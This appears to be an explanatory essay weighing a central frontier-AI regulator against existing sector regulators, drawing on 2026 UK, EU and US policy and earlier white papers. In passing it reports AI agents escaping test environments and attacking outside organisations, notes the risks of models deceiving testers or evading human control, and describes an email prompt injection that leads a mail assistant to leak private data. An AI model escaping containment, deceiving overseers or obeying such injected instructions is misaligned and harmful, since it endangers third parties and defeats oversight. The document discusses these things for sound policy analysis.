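# Should frontier AI have a central regulator, or should existing sector regulators oversee it?

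## What is being asked, and who oversees frontier AI today

A small number of companies make the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, which hospitals, banks, governments and individuals all use. Most countries oversee risky products and services through separate public bodies for fields such as medicines, banking and broadcasting. The newest AI models fit this arrangement badly because the same model is used in all of these industries, and some of the harm it could do, such as helping someone make a weapon or shut down a power grid, falls outside all of them. One proposal would give a single public body legal powers over the companies that build these models. The main alternative would leave oversight with the existing regulators, each handling AI in its own field. Many people would divide the work between a central body and the existing regulators.

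Suppose a company in California trains a model and sells access to it in Britain. A hospital uses the model to suggest diagnoses from patients' notes. A bank uses it to screen loan applications. A software firm builds it into an accounting product. The model is also very good at finding security holes in code. A fourth customer, who signed up with a stolen credit card, uses it to look for a way into a water company's network.

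Several regulators already oversee the first three customers. The medicines regulator, which also covers medical devices, can treat diagnostic software as a device. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises how the bank treats borrowers, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can act if the loan screening discriminates. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can check how all three businesses handle personal data. The police would deal with the fourth customer, and the water company's regulator can demand that the company improve its defences. None of these bodies is responsible for deciding whether the model was safe to sell with that ability.

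In February 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked three British regulators whether there were gaps between their remits. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, said nothing came to mind immediately. He then named AI chatbots and image generators as products that do not fall squarely under the online safety law that Ofcom enforces, according to the transcript of *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). Both points are reasonable. A regulator that looks at how AI is used will see few gaps, because almost every use falls under some regulator. But no regulator is responsible for a model's ability to break into a water company's systems until a customer tries to use it.

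Regulators of single industries tend to assess the same model by its effects on their own industry. Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, says in its 2026 paper *Frontier and agentic AI* that the central question for financial regulators is whether the systems' capabilities "could materially affect critical financial services". That is the right question for a bank's supervisor, but it doesn't cover effects on other sectors, such as water supply.

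The British government has started to approach AI developers through the essential services it wants to protect. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office promised in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to explore stronger protection for hospitals and utilities through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. One critic, Smith (2026), argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a clause ministers tabled that month would go further, letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. On this reading, a developer could come under these powers as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company relied on its model.

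### The terms

A *general-purpose model* can do many different tasks and go into many different products. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and those close behind them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper that much of the later debate responds to, instead defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples include letting a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control. The definition uses "could" because most of the precautions the paper proposes apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous.

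Anderljung and colleagues' definition leaves out narrow systems, no matter how harmful they are. They cite an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery program to look for poisons, and it produced more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. They would leave such a program to more targeted rules.

Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of workshops for two Washington research centres in 2023, noted that people use "frontier" in two senses. Some mean models at or beyond the current cutting edge, while others mean any model above a certain level of risk. A model leaves the first category once better ones overtake it but stays in the second permanently, so the second keeps growing. Toner and Fist thought the first definition more workable for a regulator, but it can leave out models that are still dangerous. A model that can help to make a nerve agent in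 2026 can still do so in 2029, when it may be nowhere near the frontier.

The *developer* is the company that trains a model, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. EU law uses the term "provider", which does not match "developer" exactly. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces this definition. The hospital and the bank in the example are deployers. The software firm never trained a model, but it sells an AI product under its own name, so it is a provider of that product.

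A *public-safety risk* is a risk of severe harm to many people, for example through weapons, attacks on infrastructure or loss of control over an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions, treats risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. That formula is hard to apply to public-safety risks, because the severity may be enormous while the probability is unknown. Much of the disagreement about regulators is over what a government should do under that uncertainty.

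### What a regulator can do

Regulators set rules, gather information, approve products or activities before they begin, inspect, order corrections, and punish. Few have all six powers. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has most of them over the developers of the most advanced models. These developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model, but they do not have to wait for permission. They must also assess and reduce the model's large-scale risks. According to the European Commission, since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to request information and access to a model for testing, require measures to reduce risk, and fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Office prefers to begin by talking with developers about how they handle risk, in what it calls technical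 compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers only when talking is not enough.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, has some of the best model testers in any government but no power to order anything. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in November 2026 that AISI "is not a regulator" (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). Developers give the institute access voluntarily. The committee pointed out that this doesn't guarantee access to a model before release or disclosure of incidents. It also doesn't settle what happens when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee listed ten gaps in the British framework, including no legal right of access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment.

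No general AI law will close those gaps soon. The government wants international agreement first, and hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to get it, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC on 6 December that a national law could cut Britain off from the newest models, as reported in Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026).

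Because a regulator can have some of these powers without the others, people who say they want a central regulator for frontier AI may have very different institutions in mind. The most modest is a registry. Toner and Fist thought in 2023 that the United States could set one up almost immediately, with developers reporting how much computing power they used to train a model, how it scored on tests for dangerous abilities, and how they guarded it against theft. They considered compulsory safety tests premature because nobody had agreed on which tests to run. The most demanding is licensing, under which a developer needs permission to release a model, or perhaps even to train one. Anderljung and colleagues treated licensing as one option for enforcing safety standards, alongside a supervisory body that finds and penalises breaches.

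### Who regulates, and when

People debating frontier AI often conflate two questions: whether one body or many should regulate it, and whether regulators should act before harm occurs (*proactive* regulation) or afterwards (*reactive* regulation). The two choices are independent, and examples of all four combinations exist. They are easy to conflate because people who want a central body usually want it to act early, while people who trust sector regulators are often content to let them respond to actual harm.

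| | Acts before harm | Acts after harm or a breach |
|---|---|---|
| **One body for frontier models, whatever the industry** | The EU's AI Office oversees how developers assess and reduce the risks of their most advanced models | The European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations |
| **Many bodies, each with one industry or one kind of harm** | A medicines regulator decides whether a company may sell a new drug | Ofcom investigates the social network X over its AI chatbot, Grok |

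Medicines approval is one of the most proactive forms of regulation, and a sector regulator handles it. A company must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. At the February hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drew the comparison with medicines and asked whether any of the three regulators could give or refuse prior approval for a new AI product. The witnesses from the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission said they could not. Parliament could give them that power, or give it to the medicines regulator for AI in hospitals, without creating a central body.

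The top right of the table is less familiar. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had also reached the internet during tests and attacked outside organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October, and formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). So in its best-known case, the one central regulator with real powers over frontier developers is acting after the incidents. That is partly bad luck with timing, because OpenAI's disclosure came before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August.

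The agents in the same episode did their damage while the companies were testing them, so acting before a model's release does not always mean acting before harm. A rule that took effect only when a developer put a model on sale would not have covered the tests. Anderljung and colleagues argued for intervention during development as well as at release and afterwards, and the events of 2026 support the case for intervening during development.

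Some real institutions also fall into more than one of the table's categories. William Malcolm of the ICO told the committee that his office regulates the whole economy, with powers that extend from the training of a model to the app on a phone. But those powers cover only personal data, so the ICO belongs in the lower row. It cannot veto a product, but organisations must consult it about certain high-risk uses of data, so it acts both before and after harm occurs.

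### Frontier models only, or all AI

A central regulator could cover only frontier models or all AI, and the arguments for and against it differ between the two cases. This ambiguity causes more confusion than either of the previous two.

The AI Act's definition of an AI system shows how wide the second remit would be. It covers any machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which includes face recognition, video recommendations and much credit scoring. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told the committee about the British tax authority's attempt to use AI to find people who were still claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, they had not permanently left. The system was working from poor data. Some people, for example,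 had flown out and come home over the Irish land border, and others had never boarded a flight. A body that tests whether frontier models can help with weapons would have had nothing to contribute in this case.

Toner and Fist argued in 2023 that many of AI's harms, including algorithmic discrimination and job losses, do not come mainly from the most advanced systems, so rules for frontier models would not address them. They meant this as a reason to have other rules too, and Anderljung and colleagues likewise presented frontier regulation as an addition to existing efforts. The variety of AI's everyday harms is therefore a good argument against one regulator for all AI, but a weak one against a regulator for frontier models. Similarly, a model's ability to help with cyberattacks does not show that a central body should take oversight of loan decisions away from the financial regulator. Breeze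 asked the committee whether AI is more like electricity, which governments mostly leave to the sectors where it matters, or more like pharmaceuticals. The answer may well differ between a credit-scoring program and a frontier model.

A frontier-only regulator must define which AI counts as frontier, a problem that a regulator for all AI avoids. The usual proposal is a threshold of training compute, the amount of computation that goes into making a model. Compute is fairly easy to measure, it tracks capability reasonably well, and a high threshold spares small companies. Toner and Fist doubted that a compute threshold would work for long by itself, because new methods may need less compute and companies would have a reason to count it in ways that keep them below the threshold. They compared it with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led some customers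 to split large sums into small ones. Test scores, development cost and number of users could supplement the threshold, if the regulator has authority to revise the criteria as the technology changes.

### The position in December 2026

In the United Kingdom, no body has legal authority specifically over frontier developers. AISI tests models by agreement, and existing regulators oversee AI where it is used. In the United States, no federal statute puts one body in charge of frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, tests them, and bills before Congress would go further. For now, the government relies on powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. In the European Union, the AI Office has had enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models since August, while other bodies share enforcement of the rest of the AI Act (Help Net Security,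 *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

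## The case for a central regulator that acts before harm

People who want other governments to create something like the EU's AI Office, or something stronger, rely on an argument with several steps. Few of them spell out every step, but the full argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some frontier models could help to cause severe harm to many people, and developers cannot reliably tell in advance which models or what kind of harm.
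2. Much of this danger comes with the model. After release, nobody can dependably stop people from misusing it, and if copies have spread, nobody can recall them.
3. Existing regulators, courts and police act mainly where people use AI, or after harm, and so leave a large part of the danger uncovered.
4. Public officials with access to developers' information could recognise serious dangers early enough to prevent harm.
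5. One body would do this better than several bodies sharing the work.
6. The harm that body prevented would outweigh the damage it might do by abusing its power, favouring the companies it oversees or holding back useful products.

Conclusion: governments should give a single public body legal powers over frontier developers, including the power to act before harm occurs.

A person can accept most of these premises and still reject the conclusion. Defenders of sector oversight dispute premise 3. They think existing regulators could cover the dangers with more money and perhaps some new powers, and the best evidence on this is what those regulators managed to do in 2026. People who believe that harm depends mainly on who uses a model, and for what, dispute premise 2. Sceptics about safety testing dispute premise 4. Proposals to split the work between a central body and sector regulators modify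 premise 5 but keep most of the argument. Fears of regulatory capture or political abuse bear on premise 6. The records of medicines, nuclear, financial and biotechnology regulators are relevant to premises 4 and 6, because officials in those fields have spent decades trying to spot dangers early without stifling an industry.

### Why frontier models are hard to regulate

Premises 1 and 2 draw heavily on a 2023 white paper by Anderljung and 23 colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Not all 24 endorsed everything in it. They described three problems that set frontier models apart from most other software.

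A developer may not know what its model can do. A model's average performance improves smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Language models went suddenly from failing to succeeding at unscrambling words, modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, though researchers dispute how sudden these jumps were. A stronger argument is that users keep finding new abilities after release. For example, someone discovered that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers. Access to a calculator or a search engine also extends what a model can do without changing the model itself. A test at release can therefore miss abilities that depend on later tools and prompting methods.

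This evidence also poses a problem for premise 4. Anderljung and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that some of a model's abilities are discovered only once a million people are using it. If that is right, a regulator who tests models before release will miss some abilities too. The group therefore proposed that developers repeat a lighter risk assessment about every three months and before any large update, and that they keep the ability to withdraw a model at short notice.

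Developers also struggle to control how people use a model after release. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways around the training. An attacker can send an email that looks innocent to the recipient but contains instructions for the AI assistant that reads their mail to pass on private data. Some misuse is even harder to block because the task itself is ordinary. A model can use the same writing ability for a company's newsletter or a propaganda campaign, and its developer often can't tell which it is helping with. This difficulty also supports oversight by sector regulators, since a regulator who watches how people use a model may see context that its developer cannot.

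Models also spread quickly. In 2023 a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to train and far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. In February of that year Meta announced its LLaMA model and let researchers apply for access. Within a week people had posted the model's files on several websites. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, took longer to match, but researchers published a free program of similar ability about two years after DeepMind announced it. Thieves can also take a model before its developer has released it to anyone.

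Anderljung and colleagues thought sector-specific rules were valuable but would probably miss some of the gravest risks. Officials can regulate hospitals and power companies because they know who they are, but criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do not cooperate with regulators. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that his agency's powers over AI are "really at the deployment and use-case level", and only in the sectors Parliament has assigned to it. Such powers do little about users who belong to no regulated sector.

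One reply is that the criminal still has to get past the target's defences, which sector regulators can strengthen. A water company can secure its network, and a company that makes DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. Anderljung and colleagues supported DNA screening as a complement to rules for developers. Whether defences could replace those rules depends on how quickly defences improve compared with the models, which the group listed among its main uncertainties.

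The approach also depends on frontier models staying expensive to make. If millions of people could afford to train one, the group conceded, governments might do better to regulate use and build defences. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, already cause part of this problem. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that Chinese developers are releasing increasingly capable open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. It added that American and Chinese firms make most of the leading models, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A British regulator could stop a company from selling a model in Britain, but it could do very little about a file that people had already downloaded.

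### What the regulator would do

Anderljung and colleagues said a government would need three "building blocks": a process for setting safety standards, ways for officials to see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. Experts from industry, universities and civil society would work out the standards, which could begin as voluntary good practice and later become law. Officials would learn about developers' work through compulsory reports, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers. To enforce the standards, a government could start with voluntary certification, then add fines, public naming of offenders and, as the strictest measure, licences.

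The group also proposed a first set of standards. Developers would assess each model for dangerous abilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. Outside experts would check the assessment, with enough time and access to do it properly. The result would then determine how the developer could release the model, if at all:

| Result of the assessment | Example | What the developer does |
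|---|---|---|
| Severe risk is extremely unlikely | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | Releases it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that understands scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Keeps the model's files from high-risk parties and watches closely, perhaps for a year |
| Severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines and could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Checks who its customers are, limits retraining and forbids some uses |
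| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Withholds it, guards it against theft and considers deleting it |

Few people would object to withholding the pandemic assistant. The vaccine assistant is a harder case because it has real benefits as well as real dangers, and the decision to release it depends on whether its safeguards are good enough. A company that judges its own safeguards has a strong commercial incentive to find them adequate, which is the main reason for wanting a public body to make or check the decision.

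Fines come after a breach, so Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing as a way to act sooner. A government could require a licence to release a model, as it does for a medicine, or to begin training one. The United States already controls some kinds of research. Anyone who wants to test an experimental aircraft there needs a special certificate, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections. The group thought licences for release alone might not be enough, because companies use models internally before releasing them, and the models can be stolen during that time. But they thought licensing was justified only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and that it might be too heavy a burden for the models of 2023. It has become much easier to argue that such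 evidence exists since developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had attacked outside organisations during tests.

### Does this need a single new body?

None of the proposals in the white paper requires a new institution. In a footnote about who should enforce the standards, Anderljung and colleagues wrote, "We do not here opine on which new or existing agencies would be best". They also left for later the question of where governments might need new bodies. A country could adopt all of their building blocks by having its standards institute write the tests, a government department collect the reports and an existing enforcement agency impose the fines. They argue for certain functions, which lends little support to premise 5, although people often cite the paper in support of a central regulator.

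In *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy organisation, proposed a central regulator whose requirements would rise with a model's capabilities. The group was replying to companies such as NVIDIA and IBM, which had suggested that aviation regulators should handle AI in aviation, medical regulators AI in medicine, and so on. It accepted that this would have made sense about five years earlier, when nearly every AI system did one narrow job and a government could hold the riskiest jobs to a higher standard. But it argued that general-purpose models bring dangers that regulating by use doesn't address: misuse across many fields at once, very rapid progress, and systems that escape human control.

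The Center for AI Policy gives five reasons for making the regulator central, some better than others. It says that a central regulator would be proactive and examine models before release, but these are reasons to regulate early, which a medicines regulator already does within one industry. It also expects less duplicated work and better coordination, which is more relevant. If the aviation, medicines and banking regulators each had to find out whether the same model deceives its testers, they would need three teams of scarce specialists to do the same work. However, a shared testing unit with no legal powers could also prevent this duplication.

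The remaining reason for a central regulator is that some new AI abilities fall outside every existing regulator's remit. A shared testing unit would not be enough for these abilities, because nobody would have clear authority to act on its findings. Britain is close to this position, since AISI can test a model but no British body has a specific power to hold back its release.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI statutes should regulate large developers as companies, rather than particular models or their uses. This approach would make a single regulator easier to justify. The same people at a company decide how to train a model, how to protect it and when to release it, and it would be odd for them to answer to a different authority for each industry that buys the model.

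### Supervision instead of fixed rules

Bank supervision is the usual model for regulating companies before they cause harm. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Wills proposes that governments oversee AI companies much as they oversee banks. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at any level, look at new products before launch and require changes when something worries them. Wills defines supervision as oversight in which officials can demand information that a company would not publish and have discretion over how to respond. They might offer informal advice, ask for a change, delay a launch or begin formal enforcement.

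Supervision gives officials a lot of discretion, which is dangerous in the wrong hands. In the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills says governments should use supervision only when no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters enough to justify that risk, and supervision could achieve it.

Most of the argument about frontier AI concerns the first of these, that fixed rules would fail. Wills points out that the field changes fast enough to make detailed rules obsolete. The most serious risks are also still speculative, so a legislature that wrote detailed rules today would be guessing, and might burden harmless work while missing dangerous work. Supervisors could watch closely for now, learn how the companies operate, and impose heavier demands if the evidence justified them. He presents this as both less burdensome for industry and safer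 for the public.

In *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, Michael Bennett builds on Wills and adds that companies learn to satisfy predictable reporting requirements without becoming any safer, which is harder to do when a supervisor may ask for anything. He also thinks the gravest risks will probably arise inside the companies, when they use their most advanced models for their own research. A regulator that acted only when a new model went on sale would be too late to address those risks.

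Some fixed rules can work for frontier AI. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) proposes starting with broad principles in law, such as a duty to reduce the risks from frontier systems to an acceptable level, and having regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers meet them. But the paper notes that legislators can already specify some things in detail, such as the kinds of information developers must report. A rule requiring companies to report serious incidents within a few days would remain suitable enough over time, though a rule specifying which tests a model must pass probably would not.

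Under Wills's scheme, a law would bar developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would first receive regular reports, then ask for more detail and attend internal meetings. Early on, they might do little more than pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, order changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

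Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, gives a recent example of why such access might be useful. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told the Prime Minister on 30 November that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about how the company was using AI. A company can have good reasons to keep such material from its competitors, but it has much weaker reasons to keep it from a public official with a duty of secrecy. Wills admits, though, that the official would then become a target for hackers.

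Supervising a handful of companies would not take a large organisation. According to Bennett, in 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. He counts three to six American companies at the frontier, so teams of the same size would require 45 to 120 people, plus managers and support staff. The main difficulty would be recruiting them, since AI companies pay far more than governments. If frontier capabilities became cheap enough for dozens of companies to reach, the arrangement might no longer be practical.

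Bennett also mentions a difference between AI and banking that could count against the whole proposal. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors have agreed measures of risk, such as the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor's core, whereas there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. He takes this as a further reason for flexibility, since legislators can't base a rule on a measure that doesn't exist. That seems right, but a supervisor without such a measure also has little basis for challenging a company's assurance that its model is safe, and Wills's third condition was that supervision must be able to work. Better information and experience would help, though neither guarantees that officials would see a danger in time.

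The comparison with banks also makes the choice between central and sector regulation look less stark, because bank supervisors are sector regulators. A body that supervised only frontier developers would treat building advanced models as an industry with its own hazards, while the financial regulator would still oversee how banks use those models. Wills wants something close to this, and warns supervisors to concentrate on the most serious risks and stay out of areas that other regulators handle better.

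### Two parliamentary reports

Parliament's view has changed. Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee considered Britain's sector-based approach the right one in the last report of the 2019–24 Parliament. In the autumn of 2026, two other committees called for new laws within about two months of each other. Their reasons differ enough that the two calls should not be read as support for the same institution.

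The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is mainly worried about security. It began its inquiry in October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then put their evidence to representatives of the leading companies, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its November report also argues that the country will not get the full economic benefit of AI if people don't trust the technology. It cites estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. On this view, safety law is part of growth policy. The argument is plausible, but the estimates don't show how much of the gain depends on trust, or how much a regulator would add to it.

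Most of the committee's ten gaps correspond to the building blocks of 2023. Besides lacking rules on access to models, incident reporting and halting a release, Britain has no official definition of which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable. Nobody independently verifies what companies say about safety, developers need not produce evidence of safety before a release, and whistleblowers have too little protection. The other three gaps concern models used only inside the company that trained them, irreversible releases, and compensation for people who are harmed.

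Closing those gaps would take an authority with powers over training as well as release, which AISI lacks. The committee also wants elected politicians, advised by researchers, to decide which risks society should accept. AISI can measure how well a model attacks networks, but whether the public should accept the resulting danger is a political decision. The committee does not expect any single measure to be enough, and suggests that Britain may need a combination of targeted regulation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

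The Joint Committee on Human Rights started with people whom AI has already affected. It heard about fake sexual images of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good cause. It found that many people never learn that AI played a part in a decision about them, and that developers can pass legal responsibility on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations are often smaller and less able to prevent the harm.

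The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposes one independent regulator for AI in general. The body would be the central place to raise concerns, would monitor harm, and could issue codes of practice, require openness and punish wrongdoing. High-risk systems would need approval in advance, while simple ones would face lighter rules. Baroness Chakrabarti's comparison with medicines also supports a dedicated body. Although medicines also raise questions of privacy and human rights, "We would not dream of not having a specific medicines regulator", she told the February hearing, according to Computer Weekly.

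The committee complains that the law is patchy, that nobody coordinates the regulators, and that an injured person may have nowhere to seek redress. This reasoning barely relies on unexpected capabilities, because these problems would remain even if models stopped improving. According to a UK Parliament transcript, one witness objected to the government's earlier plans on similar grounds, telling the inquiry that a bill about "tomorrow's models, not today's" would be too narrow to deal with the effects of systems such as ChatGPT.

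A regulator with the human rights committee's remit would have to watch a vast number of ordinary systems as well as a few extraordinary ones, and it would need experts in discrimination law as much as experts in cyberattacks. Wills advises against such a broad remit, and the gaps the business committee describes fit his narrower model better. But both committees want somebody to be able to stop a dangerous system before release.

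### The government's answer

Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that the government had two months to reply to the human rights committee. Nine days after that report came out, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to Byrne that the government was still examining how "our existing institutions and regulatory framework need to respond" and had ruled nothing out. The government had neither accepted nor rejected a new regulator.

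The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, went further when Byrne questioned him on 30 November. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He read from a letter in which AISI warned, with much uncertainty, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He proposed four principles. Humans must keep control of AI at every level. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps based inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage those risks. And governments should aim to maximise AI's benefits while reducing the danger.

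Byrne said the principles echoed his committee's report, and two of them, on incident reporting and independent verification, do match gaps the report listed. But Burnham offered the principles as the start of an international conversation ahead of Britain's G20 presidency, and none of the four principles names a body to enforce them. An expert who works inside a company at its invitation also has a much weaker position than one with a legal right to be there, as Byrne's complaint about the redacted evidence shows.

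### Prohibition

Some proposals would ban certain AI systems altogether. The human rights committee wants to ban AI used for subliminal manipulation or for inferring people's emotions. It would also ban very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those with "the capacity to evade effective human control", as Rijo reports. A public consultation would decide exactly which systems are banned.

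In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. The bill would outlaw AI that far surpasses human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A department that enforces a ban would go well beyond the registry that Toner and Fist thought feasible in 2023. It would also have less discretion than the supervisors Wills describes, because Congress would already have decided the most important question, which is whether to allow such systems.

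The department would still have to recognise a forbidden system, preferably before it was finished, so the wording of the precursor traits is critical. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the ban would cover existing models. In November Casar named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress. It would prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

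## The case for leaving oversight with existing sector regulators

A ban on recursive self-improvement would need a definition that officials could enforce. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, the American technology commentator Lorica (2026) is not sure what such a ban would prohibit without a clear definition. He asks whether it would cover a coding agent that improves a company's training software, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. He would rather apply existing laws to AI within particular industries, which is also roughly the British government's policy.

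Supporters of sector regulation argue that the same AI system can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so whoever oversees it needs to understand the setting. Existing regulators understand their own industries, and most of the law they enforce already applies to AI. A new body would duplicate their powers and take years to build. Supporters add that governments can defend against criminals and hostile states by strengthening the networks, laboratories and services these attackers would target, whatever models they use.

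Most of these claims concern ordinary uses of AI, such as lending, hiring and diagnosis, and are fairly convincing for those uses. Only the claim about strengthening defences deals directly with public-safety risks. Someone could therefore accept nearly the whole case and still want a regulator for frontier developers.

### Harm depends on the setting

In its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the British government argued that a chatbot that sorts customers' requests for an online clothing shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot that helps with medical diagnosis. Because risks also vary within an industry, it argued against treating every use of AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk. Software that checks machinery for superficial scratches, for example, poses little risk even in a power station.

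Mary-Ann Stephenson of the Equality and Human Rights Commission told the Joint Committee on Human Rights at its February hearing about a Home Office report, which found that a face-matching algorithm for the police national database produced false matches for Black women at rates of up to 9.9%. She added that police in London had used live facial recognition much more in areas with larger minority-ethnic populations. Anyone who tests the software can find the false matches, but not the uneven use, which results from police decisions about where to deploy it.

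A regulator who knows an industry is more likely to notice when an AI system used there makes unusual decisions. For example, a financial supervisor who has read thousands of loan files will have some idea of what an odd pattern of refusals looks like, while an AI specialist may not.

Sector regulators' knowledge of their industries helps much less with harm that starts outside them. Experience of lending doesn't help a bank supervisor judge whether a model can help somebody grow a dangerous virus. The setting still matters, since a vaccine researcher and a terrorist might ask a model the same question, but the developer may be the only organisation with a chance of telling them apart, because it can see the account and the conversation.

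### How Britain came to regulate at the point of use

The 2023 white paper, published under a Conservative government, asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The principles had no legal force at first. Ministers rejected a new regulator for all AI because they expected it to cause confusion and to conflict with the work of existing experts. Their plan still included a small central team within government to watch for risks across the economy.

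The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new Labour government's programme, said that the government would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, but no bill followed. In January 2026 the government instead wrote to 19 regulators, asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI. A special fund helps regulators build their skills. The medicines regulator, for example, is developing an AI tool to predict how proposed new drugs would interact with others in heart patients.

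Baroness Lloyd, a junior minister, told the House of Lords on 4 June 2026 that because AI is a general-purpose technology, the government believes "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Harper, who had served in the government that wrote the white paper, also opposed a single AI regulator. But he wanted a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt the principles, and he asked why the government had dropped its original commitment to legislate.

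Lloyd replied that regulators understand the risks in their own sectors, how firms there use AI, the dangers to consumers and the state of competition. She added that laws such as the Online Safety Act already apply to AI. Her answer is a good reason to leave credit scoring with the financial regulator. But it does not explain what became of the 2024 promise of requirements for frontier developers, which were not proposed as a way to regulate credit scoring.

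She said "most", which leaves room for exceptions, though she did not list any. The closest to an exception is AISI, which she praised at length. She said it had tested more than 30 models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards in response to its findings. The government therefore already accepts that somebody should examine frontier models before release, but it has so far declined to make the examination compulsory.

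### How far existing law reaches

Much of the law that applies to AI is not specific to AI. A bank that discriminates against borrowers breaks the Equality Act whether a model, a spreadsheet or a clerk made the decisions. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a hearing on 25 February that legal responsibilities are the same for AI as for linear regression, a much older statistical method (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Such laws have an advantage over the detailed technical rules that Wills criticises, because Parliament does not have to define AI first and a new kind of model does not make them obsolete.

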